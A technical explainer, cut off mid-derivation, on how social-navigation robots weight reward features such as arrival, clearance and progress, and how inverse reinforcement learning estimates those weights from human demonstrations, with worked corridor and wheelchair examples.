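# Goal-oriented reward functions for social robots: how inverse reinforcement learning weights their features

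## Social robots, reward functions and learning from demonstrations

A social robot is a robot with a physical body that interacts with people and follows the norms of behaviour they expect of it. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) treats both the body and the interaction as essential, so a talking character on a screen does not qualify. A delivery robot carrying medicines down a hospital corridor does qualify, at least on a generous reading, because yielding or failing to yield to people is a form of interaction even if the robot never speaks. A robotic wheelchair that drives its passenger along a crowded hallway also qualifies, as does a reception robot that meets visitors at the door and leads them to an office.

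All of these robots have to reach a destination while moving around people. Their designers usually define good behaviour with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. The robot's software tries to maximise the total. Designers can write the rule by hand or use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate it from recordings of people doing the same job.

### Why the shortest path is often the wrong one

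Ordinary robot navigation means finding an efficient route that avoids collisions. The museum guides RHINO, in Bonn in 1997, and MINERVA, in Washington in 1998, ran on planning software that treated visitors as obstacles that do not react. They served thousands of tour requests, so the approach can work. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes the problems that tend to arise with it. A robot that does not predict where people are heading blocks their paths. It also surprises them, and when they dodge, the robot corrects its course and both shuffle from side to side. If the software predicts each person's movements separately, the uncertainty about everyone's movements can grow until it finds no safe path and the robot freezes.

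The same survey includes a simulation of a simple robot that heads straight for its goal and stops whenever it comes within 0.2 metres of someone. The simulated crowd moved according to the social force model, a standard way of simulating pedestrians by forces between them. The robot no longer reached its goal once the density passed about 0.2 people per square metre. A robot with no sensors, which kept going, collided in more than 70 percent of cases.

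People already share pavements with delivery robots. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of Coco robots that got in a runner's way. The company blamed an error that made several of them reroute at once, so the episode isn't evidence of how well any reward function works.

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) define a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its navigation goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps improves. They divide this into safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell where the robot is going), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of other agents and proactivity, and suggest treating each as an extra objective alongside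 reaching the destination. The weight of each objective depends on context. They give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving. A robot delivering mail in the same building should weigh the two differently.

A fixed rule about clearance would not be enough either. Francis and colleagues illustrate personal space with a radius of 1.2 metres, but in a narrow corridor a robot may have to enter that space to get past someone. The robot has to trade respecting personal space against getting past, and somebody has to decide how much weight each gets.

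### One corridor as a decision problem

Take the delivery robot in its corridor, with a door at the far end and a nurse walking towards it. Every half second the software picks a command. The usual mathematical description of this situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- The *state* describes the situation at one moment: the positions and velocities of the robot and the nurse, and the location of the door.
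- An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as keep going, slow down, stop or steer left.
- The *transition* function gives the probability of each next state after an action. Steering left almost certainly moves the robot left, but the nurse may walk straight on or step aside, and the probabilities have to cover both.
- The *reward* is the number attached to each step.
- The *discount factor*, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its face value.

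A *policy* specifies, for every state, which action the robot takes or the probability of each action. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

The Markov condition requires that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds no information about what happens next (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). The state therefore needs to include the nurse's velocity, because position alone does not distinguish someone walking towards the robot from someone standing at a noticeboard. Even velocity may not be enough, since a nurse who has just heard an alarm will move differently from one on a break.

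In a made-up example, the discount factor γ is 0.95 and arriving at the door brings a reward of 10. The straight route takes 10 steps, so its value is 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 5.99. A wider route around the nurse takes 12 steps and has a value of about 5.40. If the reward includes nothing else, the robot takes the straight route and brushes past the nurse. Adding a penalty of 1 for coming within arm's reach of a person, which happens at step 5 on the straight route, lowers that route's value by 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, to 5.21, so the robot goes around. If the penalty is halved, the straight route's value is 5.60 and the robot takes it again.

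"Within arm's reach of a person" is a *feature*, a measured quantity that the reward depends on. Its *weight*, here −1, is the number that multiplies it. Arrival is also a feature, with a weight of 10, and is called a *goal feature* because it refers to the destination. The reward is the weighted sum of the features, written w·φ, and higher is better. The robot's politeness in this corridor depends entirely on whether the size of the arm's-reach weight is above or below about 0.75.

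In practice, reward functions for robots among people have much the same terms. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists rewards for arrival, penalties for collisions and penalties for coming closer to a person than a comfortable minimum distance. Some designers add a small reward at every step for progress towards the goal, or a penalty for moving against the flow of pedestrians. Designers often set the weights by trial and error. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), for instance, uses preliminary training runs to choose weights that balance the sizes of the different terms. This is a sensible way to get a robot to learn, but the resulting weights don't measure how much pedestrians mind being crowded.

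### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Few people could state such a trade-off as a number. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, gives the example of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Yet people make trade-offs of this kind whenever they walk down a corridor. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person doing the task, taken as evidence of what that person values. It can be used in two quite different ways.

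Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions without using a reward function. It treats the recording as a list of labelled examples, each pairing a state with what the person did in it, and fits a policy to them. This is simple and can work well. The MuSoHu project recorded 100 kilometres of human walking with helmet-mounted sensors. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025) report in *Social robot navigation* that a policy cloned from those data performed strongly in the real world, but that cloning struggles in dynamic settings because it depends on a fixed set of data.

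The trouble starts when the robot makes a small mistake and lands in a situation that no demonstrator was ever in. It has nothing to copy there, so the next action is likely to be worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the standard bound. If the copied policy has an average error of ε on the demonstrator's own states, then over a path of T steps the best general guarantee on its total error grows as T²ε. Training on the states that the learner itself reaches, with correct actions supplied there, brings this down to Tε. For an error of 1 percent and 50 steps, that is the difference between 25 and one half. (These are worst cases. A cloned robot that drifts 10 centimetres off line in a wide corridor may well be fine.)

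A new building is even harder for the robot, because it has learned to steer left at a particular spot that doesn't exist there. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a cloned policy that repeats the expert's actions in familiar states and picks actions at random everywhere else. In a new environment, this policy can behave quite meaninglessly, and it may also violate any new constraint that applies there.

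Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstration to estimate the reward, and planning software then works out the actions. Given a new corridor and a new door, the software plans again with the same reward weights. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of determining the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, together with a model of its environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, contains two methods for the case where the agent's whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a limited set of recorded paths. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient.

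Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier motion, can make a learned policy unusable, while the preferences behind it may stay the same. This is the argument for calling reward functions "transferable". A person who likes a metre of clearance in one hospital presumably likes it in the next.

But the argument assumes that the estimated reward is the actual preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, warns that a reward transfers only if it captures something stable, rather than local congestion or a quirk of the sensors. Suppose everyone in the recordings keeps to the left because a row of beds stands on the right. A reward that favours left-hand walls would fit those recordings perfectly but be useless elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability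 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how demonstrators behave, the learned reward is not guaranteed to carry over to an environment with different transitions.

IRL also requires more computation than cloning. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that most of this computation goes into optimising behaviour for one candidate reward after another during training, which cloning avoids.

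### Two ways the inference can fail

Many different rewards explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy is equally good, including the demonstrator's. More practically, if recordings from an empty corridor show people walking straight to the door, any weight on closeness to others fits them equally well, because nobody was close. This may not matter for pure imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its method produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. But the undetermined weight matters when the robot has to move through a crowd.

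The list of features may also leave out something that people care about. Suppose that two visitors stand talking in the corridor and everyone in the recordings walks around them instead of between them. If the robot's features include distance to the nearest person but nothing about conversations, inverse reinforcement learning can account for the detours only through distance, so it sets that feature's weight too high. The robot then keeps much farther than necessary from people who are alone, but may still roll between two people talking from opposite walls because the gap is wide enough.

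### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs, controlled experiments, fits to recorded human movement and trials with robots support different kinds of claims about learned weights.

If two rewards provably lead to the same behaviour in a given environment, no amount of data recorded there can distinguish them. But the proof applies only when its assumptions hold, and these typically include a demonstrator who chooses optimally or departs from the optimum in a specified random way. A hospital visitor looking at a phone while trying to find the right ward may not fit either description.

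In a controlled experiment, the researcher can choose the true reward, generate demonstrations from it and check how well IRL recovers it. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing weights directly is a poor check, because rescaling a reward does not change the best behaviour, while two rewards that differ in only a few states can lead to very different behaviour. They favour comparing how well the learned policy and the expert's policy score under the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward for real pedestrians, so this measure is available only when the researcher has chosen the reward.

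Simulated people can also distort results. Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested their naive robots again among pedestrians simulated with ORCA, a popular model in which each agent does half the work of avoiding a collision. This time, the robot that drives straight ahead and the robot with no sensors both reached their goals faster than a robot running ORCA, because the crowd got out of their way. Experiments with human participants avoid this problem, but Francis and colleagues caution that instructions and laboratory surroundings change how people behave.

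Recordings show people walking in real places for their own reasons. The five scenes that researchers use most, from the ETH and UCY datasets, contain between 148 and 967 people each. Researchers usually score an algorithm by the average distance between the path it produces and the path the person took. Mavrogiannis and colleagues object that this penalises a different path that would have been just as good. They also note that most of these datasets do not record where anyone was going, which is a direct problem for goal features. Researchers commonly treat the point where a person leaves the scene as the destination, so part of what the reward is meant to explain is a guess. Recordings of people among people are also at best indirect evidence of how they would respond to a robot.

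Only trials put the robot and people in the same physical space. They range from demonstrations with a handful of encounters to field studies such as one that logged 488 robot runs in a crowded cafeteria. Field studies capture natural reactions, but no one can repeat an individual encounter. In longer deployments people get used to the robot, and Francis and colleagues relay researchers' reports that experienced robot handlers forgive errors that newcomers do not. Trials also make it hard to isolate the effect of the reward weights, because they test the whole machine, including its sensors, its predictions of where people will walk and its planning software. A robot may pass a nurse gracefully for reasons that have little to do with its reward function. To attribute the behavior to the weights, researchers would have to run the same robot in the same place with different weights.

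## Writing a goal-oriented reward as a weighted sum of features

The corridor robot's reward had two terms, one for arriving and one for coming within arm's reach of a person. The same form takes any number of terms. For an action a in a state s, the reward is

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₙφₙ(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(s,a)

where φᵢ(s,a) is the value of feature i at that step and wᵢ is its weight. Only the weights have to enter in this simple way. A feature can be as complicated as the designer likes: the distance to the nearest person, the square of that distance, or a 1 or 0 for whether the robot is about to cut between two people who are talking.

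A path's total reward is the sum over its steps. The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come out of the sum:

Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₜ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ,aₜ)]

The part in square brackets is the *feature count*, the total of feature i along the path, discounted like the reward. A path's reward is the sum of its feature counts weighted by w, so two paths with the same counts get the same reward whatever the weights. If the robot's only social feature is the number of metres it travels within arm's reach of somebody, no weights will make it give a person on crutches more room than a person leaning on a wall.

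### Weights as exchange rates

This robot's reward could have two features, metres travelled and metres travelled within arm's reach of a person, with weights of −1 and −3. A straight route of 20 metres, 2 of them within arm's reach of someone, has a reward of −20 − 6 = −26. A detour of 24 metres that stays clear of everyone has a reward of −24, so the robot takes it. It would not take a 27-metre detour, which would have a reward of −27. Because the second weight is three times the first, the robot will travel up to three extra metres to avoid each metre within arm's reach of a person.

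A change of Δᵢ in one feature count offsets a change of Δⱼ in another when wᵢΔᵢ + wⱼΔⱼ = 0. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant does not change these trade-offs, so a single weight from a paper means little without the other weights and the units of the features.

### Forms of the goal feature

Designers put the destination into the reward in several ways, and waiting affects the total reward differently in each. Suppose the door is 10 metres away, the robot covers a metre per step, and it stops for three steps to let the nurse pass. The table shows how much that pause reduces the total reward for four goal features, each with a weight of 1 and no discounting.

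| Goal feature at each step | Total over a path that reaches the door | Cost of pausing 8 m from the door | Cost of pausing 1 m from the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to the door | Minus the sum of the distances at every step | 24 | 3 |
| Progress since the previous step | The starting distance, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on arrival, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus 1 per step | Minus the number of steps | 3 | 3 |

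A penalty on distance to the goal at every step encourages the robot to move towards it. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses one for a robot arm that reaches around pillars, and adds a one-time success bonus to offset the extra penalty from detours. Among people, such a penalty makes a robot yield more readily near the end of its trip, which doesn't match any obvious social norm. This happens because waiting for the nurse is penalised eight times as heavily when the door is 8 metres away as when it is 1 metre away.

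The progress terms, by contrast, cancel when added along a path. If d₀, d₁, d₂, … are the robot's successive distances to the goal, the sum (d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … equals the first distance minus the last. Every path to the door therefore has a total progress of 10, including one that detours past the cafeteria. Without discounting, a progress term helps the robot learn where the goal is but does not favour any route over another.

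The cancellation works only if steps away from the goal count as much as steps towards it. The robot arm also has a one-sided progress term, which rewards any reduction in distance and ignores increases, so that it does not punish a necessary detour. Alone, this term would let a robot step back and forth and collect a reward on each forward step. The arm's distance penalty discourages this because it adds up while the arm stays away from the goal. *SINRL* (2025) gives steps towards the goal and steps away from it separate weights. A heavier weight on steps away gives detours a net penalty, while a lighter one lets the robot gain reward by going back and forth.

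*GLST* (2026) closes this loophole by rewarding progress only when the robot gets closer to the goal than it has ever been. According to the paper, the robot may still keep collecting these rewards in a dead end, even when what it can see already suggests that the direction is poor. Straight-line distance contributes to this problem because it shrinks as the robot approaches the wrong side of a wall. *X-NavDP* (2026) measures distance along a planned path around the obstacles instead.

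An arrival bonus is the same for every route, but discounting makes it worth more if the robot arrives sooner. In the corridor example, the three-step pause would lower the bonus's value from 5.99 to 5.13. The designer also has to decide what counts as arriving. In *X-NavDP*, the robot must be within 0.5 metres of the goal and moving slower than 0.25 metres per second, and a timer then runs for 4 seconds before the arrival counts.

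#### Standing still

If a reward function penalises closeness and collisions but doesn't reward progress, a robot can do no better than stay still and score zero. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) guards against this by rewarding progress in a two-legged robot that walks through a maze. The robot gets 100 for reaching the goal, 50 times its progress along a series of waypoints, and 0.02 for every step on which it moves forward faster than 5 centimetres per second. It loses 0.5 for touching a wall, equal to 25 of those small bonuses. *X-NavDP* discourages standing still with a penalty for moving less than 0.2 metres in 6 seconds.

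The most common remedy is a fixed penalty per step, but a robot among people is often right to stand still. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* allows for both by combining a penalty of 0.02 per step with a speed term that offsets it in proportion to how fast the robot is going. When a pedestrian comes within 1.5 metres in a 90-degree sector ahead, the offset stops and the robot receives up to 0.1 per step for slowing to a near halt. With someone 0.75 metres ahead, a waiting robot receives 0.05 and loses 0.02, a net reward of 0.03 per step. If that person never moves, the robot keeps collecting this reward, so the progress and arrival rewards it is missing, and a penalty of 9 for running out of time, have to be large enough to get it moving again.

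#### Reading an exchange rate from a published reward

The apparent trade-off between features can differ greatly from the real one. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a robot for dense crowds with a reward of 10 for arriving, −20 for a collision, 4 per metre of progress and −0.025 per step. When the gap to the nearest person falls below 0.25 metres, a penalty of 10 times the shortfall replaces the reward for progress.

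Although the weights equate a metre of progress with 160 steps of time, a detour loses no progress in the end, because of the cancellation. It only takes longer. If the robot covers 0.25 metres per step, an extra metre takes 4 steps and lowers the reward by 0.1. A single step at 0.15 metres from somebody lowers it by 1 through the penalty, and by another 1 through progress the robot never gets credit for. Ignoring discounting, avoiding that one step is therefore worth a detour of 20 metres. But at a gap of 0.26 metres the penalty is zero, so the robot has no reason to detour at all.

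### Design choices that change what a weight means

A weight of −3 per metre is the same as −0.03 per centimetre, so a larger weight does not necessarily mean a more important feature. One remedy is to divide every feature by a typical size. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) does this so that a weight of 1 means equal influence for every feature. If the typical sizes come from recordings, the weights also depend on those recordings, so the same preference would get a different weight with recordings from a busier building.

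Another remedy is to map every feature to the range from 0 to 1. *RANGER* (Pang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this in the part of its reward that covers progress and safety, with weights of 1.6 for a path that is too short, 0.4 for insufficient progress and 2 for collision risk. The shared range makes the weights easy to compare, but a feature stops changing once it reaches the end of its range. The pedestrian cost in *RANGER* starts at 1.2 metres and reaches its maximum at 0.45 metres, so passing at 0.1 metres incurs the same cost as passing at 0.4 metres.

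With a single weight on the distance to the nearest person, each extra centimetre changes the reward by the same amount, whether the person is half a metre or five metres away. The designer can instead divide the distance into bins such as near, medium and far, and give each bin a feature that is 1 or 0, with its own weight. The weights can then follow any pattern, including one in which medium is best. However, this means estimating three weights instead of one, and the reward can jump at each boundary. If "near" ends at 1 metre, the reward can differ between 99 and 101 centimetres, yet may be the same at 101 and 180 centimetres.

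Fewer collisions are always better, but people usually have a preferred speed or distance from a companion and dislike departures in either direction. A positive weight on clearance alone would make the robot stay close to the far wall of an empty lobby. Morales and Ferreri write each feature as −w|f − f\*|, where f\* is the preferred value and w is how much a departure from it matters. They let f\* vary with the situation but keep the weights fixed. *SINRL* includes a simple feature of this kind, which penalizes the difference between the robot's speed and that of each person nearby.

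Pang and colleagues instead handle changing situations by training one robot on four skills, such as yielding and joining a stream of pedestrians, and scoring each skill with its own terms and weights. For yielding, moving during the wait has a weight of 12, and failing to pick up speed afterwards has a weight of 6. The importance of waiting in the robot's reward therefore depends on the situation.

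Many designers require every weight to be zero or positive and put the minus sign into the feature. Alyassi and colleagues do this in their general formula, and Morales and Ferreri do it when they fit weights to data. The constraint rules out absurd results, such as a reward for crowding people, but it can also hide a missing feature. Suppose that people in the recordings walk close to others because the only shop in the building is crowded. An unconstrained fit might give closeness a positive reward, which would alert the researcher that a feature is missing. A constrained fit would give closeness a weight of zero, as if people were indifferent to it.

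It is also easy to write down the wrong sign. *OpenSocInt* (2026), a training environment for social navigation, defines its step term as minus a coefficient and then lists the coefficient as −5. Taken literally, this gives the robot a reward of 5 for every step, so it would be rewarded for taking longer. This is presumably a slip in the notation, but anyone who copied both the formula and the number would train the robot with the wrong sign.

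**Rules outside the sum.** Any finite penalty has a price at which the robot will pay it. With the figures from H2INT, a 1 percent chance of a collision costs 0.2, the same as 8 steps of time. The true price is higher if the collision also ends the run and forfeits the arrival bonus, but there is still a price. Designers who don't want to trade safety against time take it out of the weighted sum. In Morales and Ferreri's vehicles, a separate layer carries out a move only if the vehicle can still brake in time, whatever the weights favour. Alyassi and colleagues describe constrained reinforcement learning, in which the robot maximises its reward subject to a limit on, for example, the expected number of collisions. (A limit on an expected number is softer than a brake, since it still permits some collisions.)

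Once such a rule is in place, the weight on closeness no longer has to prevent accidents, so it can be much smaller and reflect only what people find comfortable. A closeness weight from a robot with an emergency brake is therefore not comparable with one from a robot without it.

### A worked example: the wheelchair's twelve weights

Kim and Pineau, in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a complete set of weights that is small enough to check by hand. They worked with a robotic wheelchair that sees the area in front of it through a depth camera and divides that area into a grid. From each cell the wheelchair can move straight ahead, diagonally left or diagonally right. The reward for a move depends on four features of the cell it enters:

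- *Density*: how many of the camera's measured points fall in the cell, as a stand-in for how crowded it is.
- *Speed*: how fast those points are moving.
- *Direction*: whether people are about to enter the cell. The risk is high if points are flowing in from a neighbouring cell, medium if they are coming from two cells away, and low if they are moving out.
- *Distance to the goal*.

Each feature has a high, a medium and a low bin, which makes twelve features with values of 1 or 0. Kim and Pineau chose bins to reduce the effect of noisy measurements. They estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's driving, and published these as typical values:

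| Feature | Low bin | Medium bin | High bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Speed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Direction | −2.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Distance to goal | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

These are weights for costs, so lower is better. Reversing every sign turns them into reward weights.

Suppose the wheelchair must choose between two cells, both far from the goal. The first is crowded, but the people in it are leaving. Its cost is 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0, which is a reward of 1.0. The second is almost empty, but someone is about to step into it. Its cost is −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is a reward of −0.8. The wheelchair therefore heads for the crowded cell, passing behind a walking person instead of cutting in front, as most people would. A planner that used only people's current positions would choose the other cell.

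Every move takes the wheelchair one row forward, so all paths to the same point cross the same number of cells. Adding a constant to all three weights of a feature would therefore not change how these paths compare, and only the differences between weights on the same line of the table matter. The lowest and highest weights differ by 4.0 for direction, 2.2 for density and only 0.7 for distance to the goal. If the nearly empty cell were close to the goal instead of far from it, its cost would fall to 0.1, still well above −1.0, so the goal feature is too weak to reverse this choice.

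A separate planner works out the wheelchair's route on a map and picks a point on it at the edge of the camera's view. When there is a dense cell within about 4 metres, the learned costs determine only which cells the wheelchair crosses to reach that point. Otherwise, the wheelchair follows the mapped route. Because the destination is included mainly as a fixed endpoint, the small goal weights don't show that the driver cared little about arriving. Another rule can stop the wheelchair when an obstacle comes within about a metre, whatever the costs are.

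The zeros for speed come from a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes the weights of features that explain little towards exactly zero. Kim and Pineau suggest that speed may carry no information because people in a crowd all walk at about the same speed. If so, the zeros reflect the crowd in the recordings, and speed might matter a good deal to the same driver in a building where some people run.

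### Who sets the weights today

Designers still normally choose weights by hand, as *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) confirms, and their choices vary widely. *OpenSocInt* uses 500 for reaching the goal, −500 for a collision, 10 for moving toward the goal and −100 for the social term. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* sets a penalty of 50 for driving into a visible pedestrian and 30 for hitting a wall. Its penalty for running out of time is 9, more than twice the 3.5 for a contact that the robot could not reasonably have prevented. A hospital might well want to swap those last two penalties, but nobody there took part in choosing them.

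A large recent system shows how much can depend on one hand-set weight. *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to imitate recorded paths, then improves it by reinforcement learning. The reward in the second stage combines a social term, which has a weight of 1, with terms for similarity to an expert's path, smoothness and efficient progress. The social term compares the robot's average clearance from ground where people should not walk, such as traffic lanes and lawns, with the expert's clearance. It does not include distance to people, so its name overstates what it measures. Its value is 1.0 when the two clearances are equal and 1.46 when the robot's is half a metre greater, and it can never exceed 2.

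Guo and colleagues then set the weight of the social term to zero, left everything else unchanged and trained the model again. The table also shows the model's scores on the same simulated benchmark before any reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Success rate | Route completed | Success weighted by path length | Distance on permitted ground | Time on permitted ground |
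|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.4 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, social weight zero | 84.7 | 90.3 | 78.5 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, all four terms | 86.1 | 91.2 | 77.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Without the social term, the share of distance on permitted ground is 21.1 points lower, and the robot tends to take shortcuts that people would disapprove of. It also does worse than the model trained only by imitation. With the social weight at zero, training on the remaining terms removed some of the social behavior the model had already learned from its examples, even though one of those terms rewarded similarity to an expert.

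The success rates differ by only 1.4 points, which is two or three of the benchmark's 180 cases. A designer who looked only at success would have concluded that the social term didn't matter. The two measures that changed most are closely related to the social term, since both record whether the robot stays on permitted ground. The experiment is good evidence that the weight controls what its feature measures. It doesn't show whether 1 is the right weight, because Guo and colleagues tried only 0 and 1, and it didn't measure pedestrians' opinions.

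Some researchers have a computer search for the weights. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) scores a grid of values on 5 percent of a human interaction dataset. The search produced weights of 0.035 for progress and 0.015 for the probability of a collision for a basic agent, and 0.025 and 0.030 for an agent with extra terms for social norms. Relative to progress, avoiding collisions counts almost three times as much in the second agent. Alyassi and colleagues describe a related method, AutoRL, which adjusts the weights during training to improve chosen measures of performance. They also describe methods that train a robot for several objectives at once and leave the weights to be set at deployment, which would suit a hospital whose robots carry both mail and emergency drugs.

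An automatic search finds the weights that score best on whatever its designer measures. Zhao and colleagues go beyond tuning weights and have a language model write the whole reward function as code, then revise it over many rounds. In simulated crowds with randomly varying people, a robot trained on the resulting reward succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs, against 89.4 percent for CrowdNav++, an established method with a hand-made reward. Collisions fell from 7.9 to 4.5 percent, but the share of time the robot spent intruding on people's space rose from 4.18 to 7.71 percent. This may be partly because the early rounds of the search rank candidate rewards by success, then progress, then collisions, and leave out personal space.

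Inverse reinforcement learning uses evidence of what people do instead of the designer's score. It is the less common choice in current systems, but Morales and Ferreri use it for their vehicles. They estimate only the weights this way. The features, their scales, the preferred values and the braking rule come from other sources, and each of them affects what the estimated weights mean.

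## How the weights are computed from demonstrations

In a made-up example, a nurse stands sorting charts in a corridor, and a researcher records ten people walking from one door to another. There are only three routes:

| Path | Length (m) | Metres near the nurse | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight past | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B, a small detour | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| C, a wide detour | 13 | 0 | 1 |

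The average walk is 11 metres long, including 1.3 metres near the nurse. The reward has a weight w₁ per metre of length and w₂ per metre near the nurse, both presumably negative.

Most people took B. B is better than A only if two metres near the nurse are worse than one extra metre of walking, and better than C only if one metre near the nurse is less bad than two extra metres of walking. A metre near the nurse could therefore be as bad as anything from 0.5 to 2 extra metres of walking. With any weight in that range, three of the ten walkers still made a mistake. Every method needs a way to choose a weight within the range and to handle those three walkers.

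### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoid having to choose. A policy's expected reward is w·μ, where μ stands for its expected feature counts. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's counts. If the robot's counts lie within a distance ε of these, then for any weights with a Euclidean length of at most 1,

|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference in reward between the robot and the demonstrator is at most the size of the weight vector times the distance between their average features. If the robot closely matches the demonstrator's average features, it can therefore do nearly as well even if nobody knows the true reward. The weights must be limited in size because large enough weights would turn any small mismatch into a large loss. Within this limit, a robot that averages 11.1 metres in the corridor, with 1.3 near the nurse, is at most 0.1 worse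 than the walkers.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng use a loop:

1. Start a list with any policy and compute its expected feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

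Step 2 uses the same calculation as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points. Here, one group is the demonstrator's counts and the other is the counts from the robot's attempts.

Suppose the robot starts with path A. On average, the walkers go 1 metre farther than path A but walk 1.7 metres less near the nurse, so the first weights are about 0.51 for length and −0.86 for distance near the nurse. These weights reward the robot for walking farther, so it takes C. With A and C on the list, the widest margin is 0.49, when both weights are −0.71, and the best path is B. With B added, a robot that picks A, B or C at random in the proportions 2:7:1 matches the walkers' average exactly, so the margin is zero and the loop stops.

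The last weights equate a metre near the nurse with exactly one metre of detour, but the guarantee doesn't support this figure. In Abbeel and Ng's own experiment, for example, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one whose highest priority was to avoid collisions. The learned car copied every style recognisably, but the weights for the nice style were −0.077 for a collision, 0.032 for the right lane and 0.008 for the middle lane. Taken at face value, these weights make a tenth of a second in collision as bad as about a third of a second in the middle lane instead of the right.

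With four features, a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 1 on a scale where the total reward cannot exceed 20, the proof requires about 16,000 recorded paths for 95 percent confidence. That many paths are sufficient but clearly not necessary, since two minutes of driving were enough in the simulator.

Replanning in every round can take more computation. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) used the loop to teach swarms of 20 small robots where to position themselves, with five demonstrations per mission. The swarms typically reproduced the demonstrations well after about 10 of the 50 rounds, but each round could use up to 10,000 simulation runs.

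Matching averages also does not determine how the robot behaves on each trip. A robot that travels three metres beside people on half its trips and avoids them on the other half has the same average as one that always travels 1.5 metres beside them. A weighted sum scores the two equally, though the people nearby might not find them equally good.

If no weights make the demonstrator's policy the best, the widest margin may be zero, with all the weights at zero too. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford lecture notes, describes a remedy called maximum margin planning. It looks for the smallest weights under which the demonstrator beats each alternative policy by a margin, and the required margin is wider for policies that differ more from the demonstrator's. A slack variable lets the demonstrator fall short of these margins, with a penalty whose size the designer sets.

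### Maximum-entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) keep the requirement that the counts match and choose, from the distributions that meet it, the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where ζ is a path and P(ζ) is its probability. This is the most evenly spread of those distributions, so it adds no preference between paths beyond what matching the counts requires.

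Let f(ζ) be the feature counts of path ζ, and f̄ their average over the demonstrations. To maximise the entropy subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̄ and Σ P(ζ) = 1, attach a multiplier wᵢ to each feature and a multiplier ν to the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + ν = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′

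The multipliers are the reward weights. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Doubling all the weights still doesn't change which path is best, but it now means people choose that path more consistently. The data can therefore determine the size of the weights as well as their ratios.

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

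L(w) = w·f̄ − log Z(w)

and the derivative of log Z(w) with respect to wᵢ is the expected count of feature i. So the gradient is

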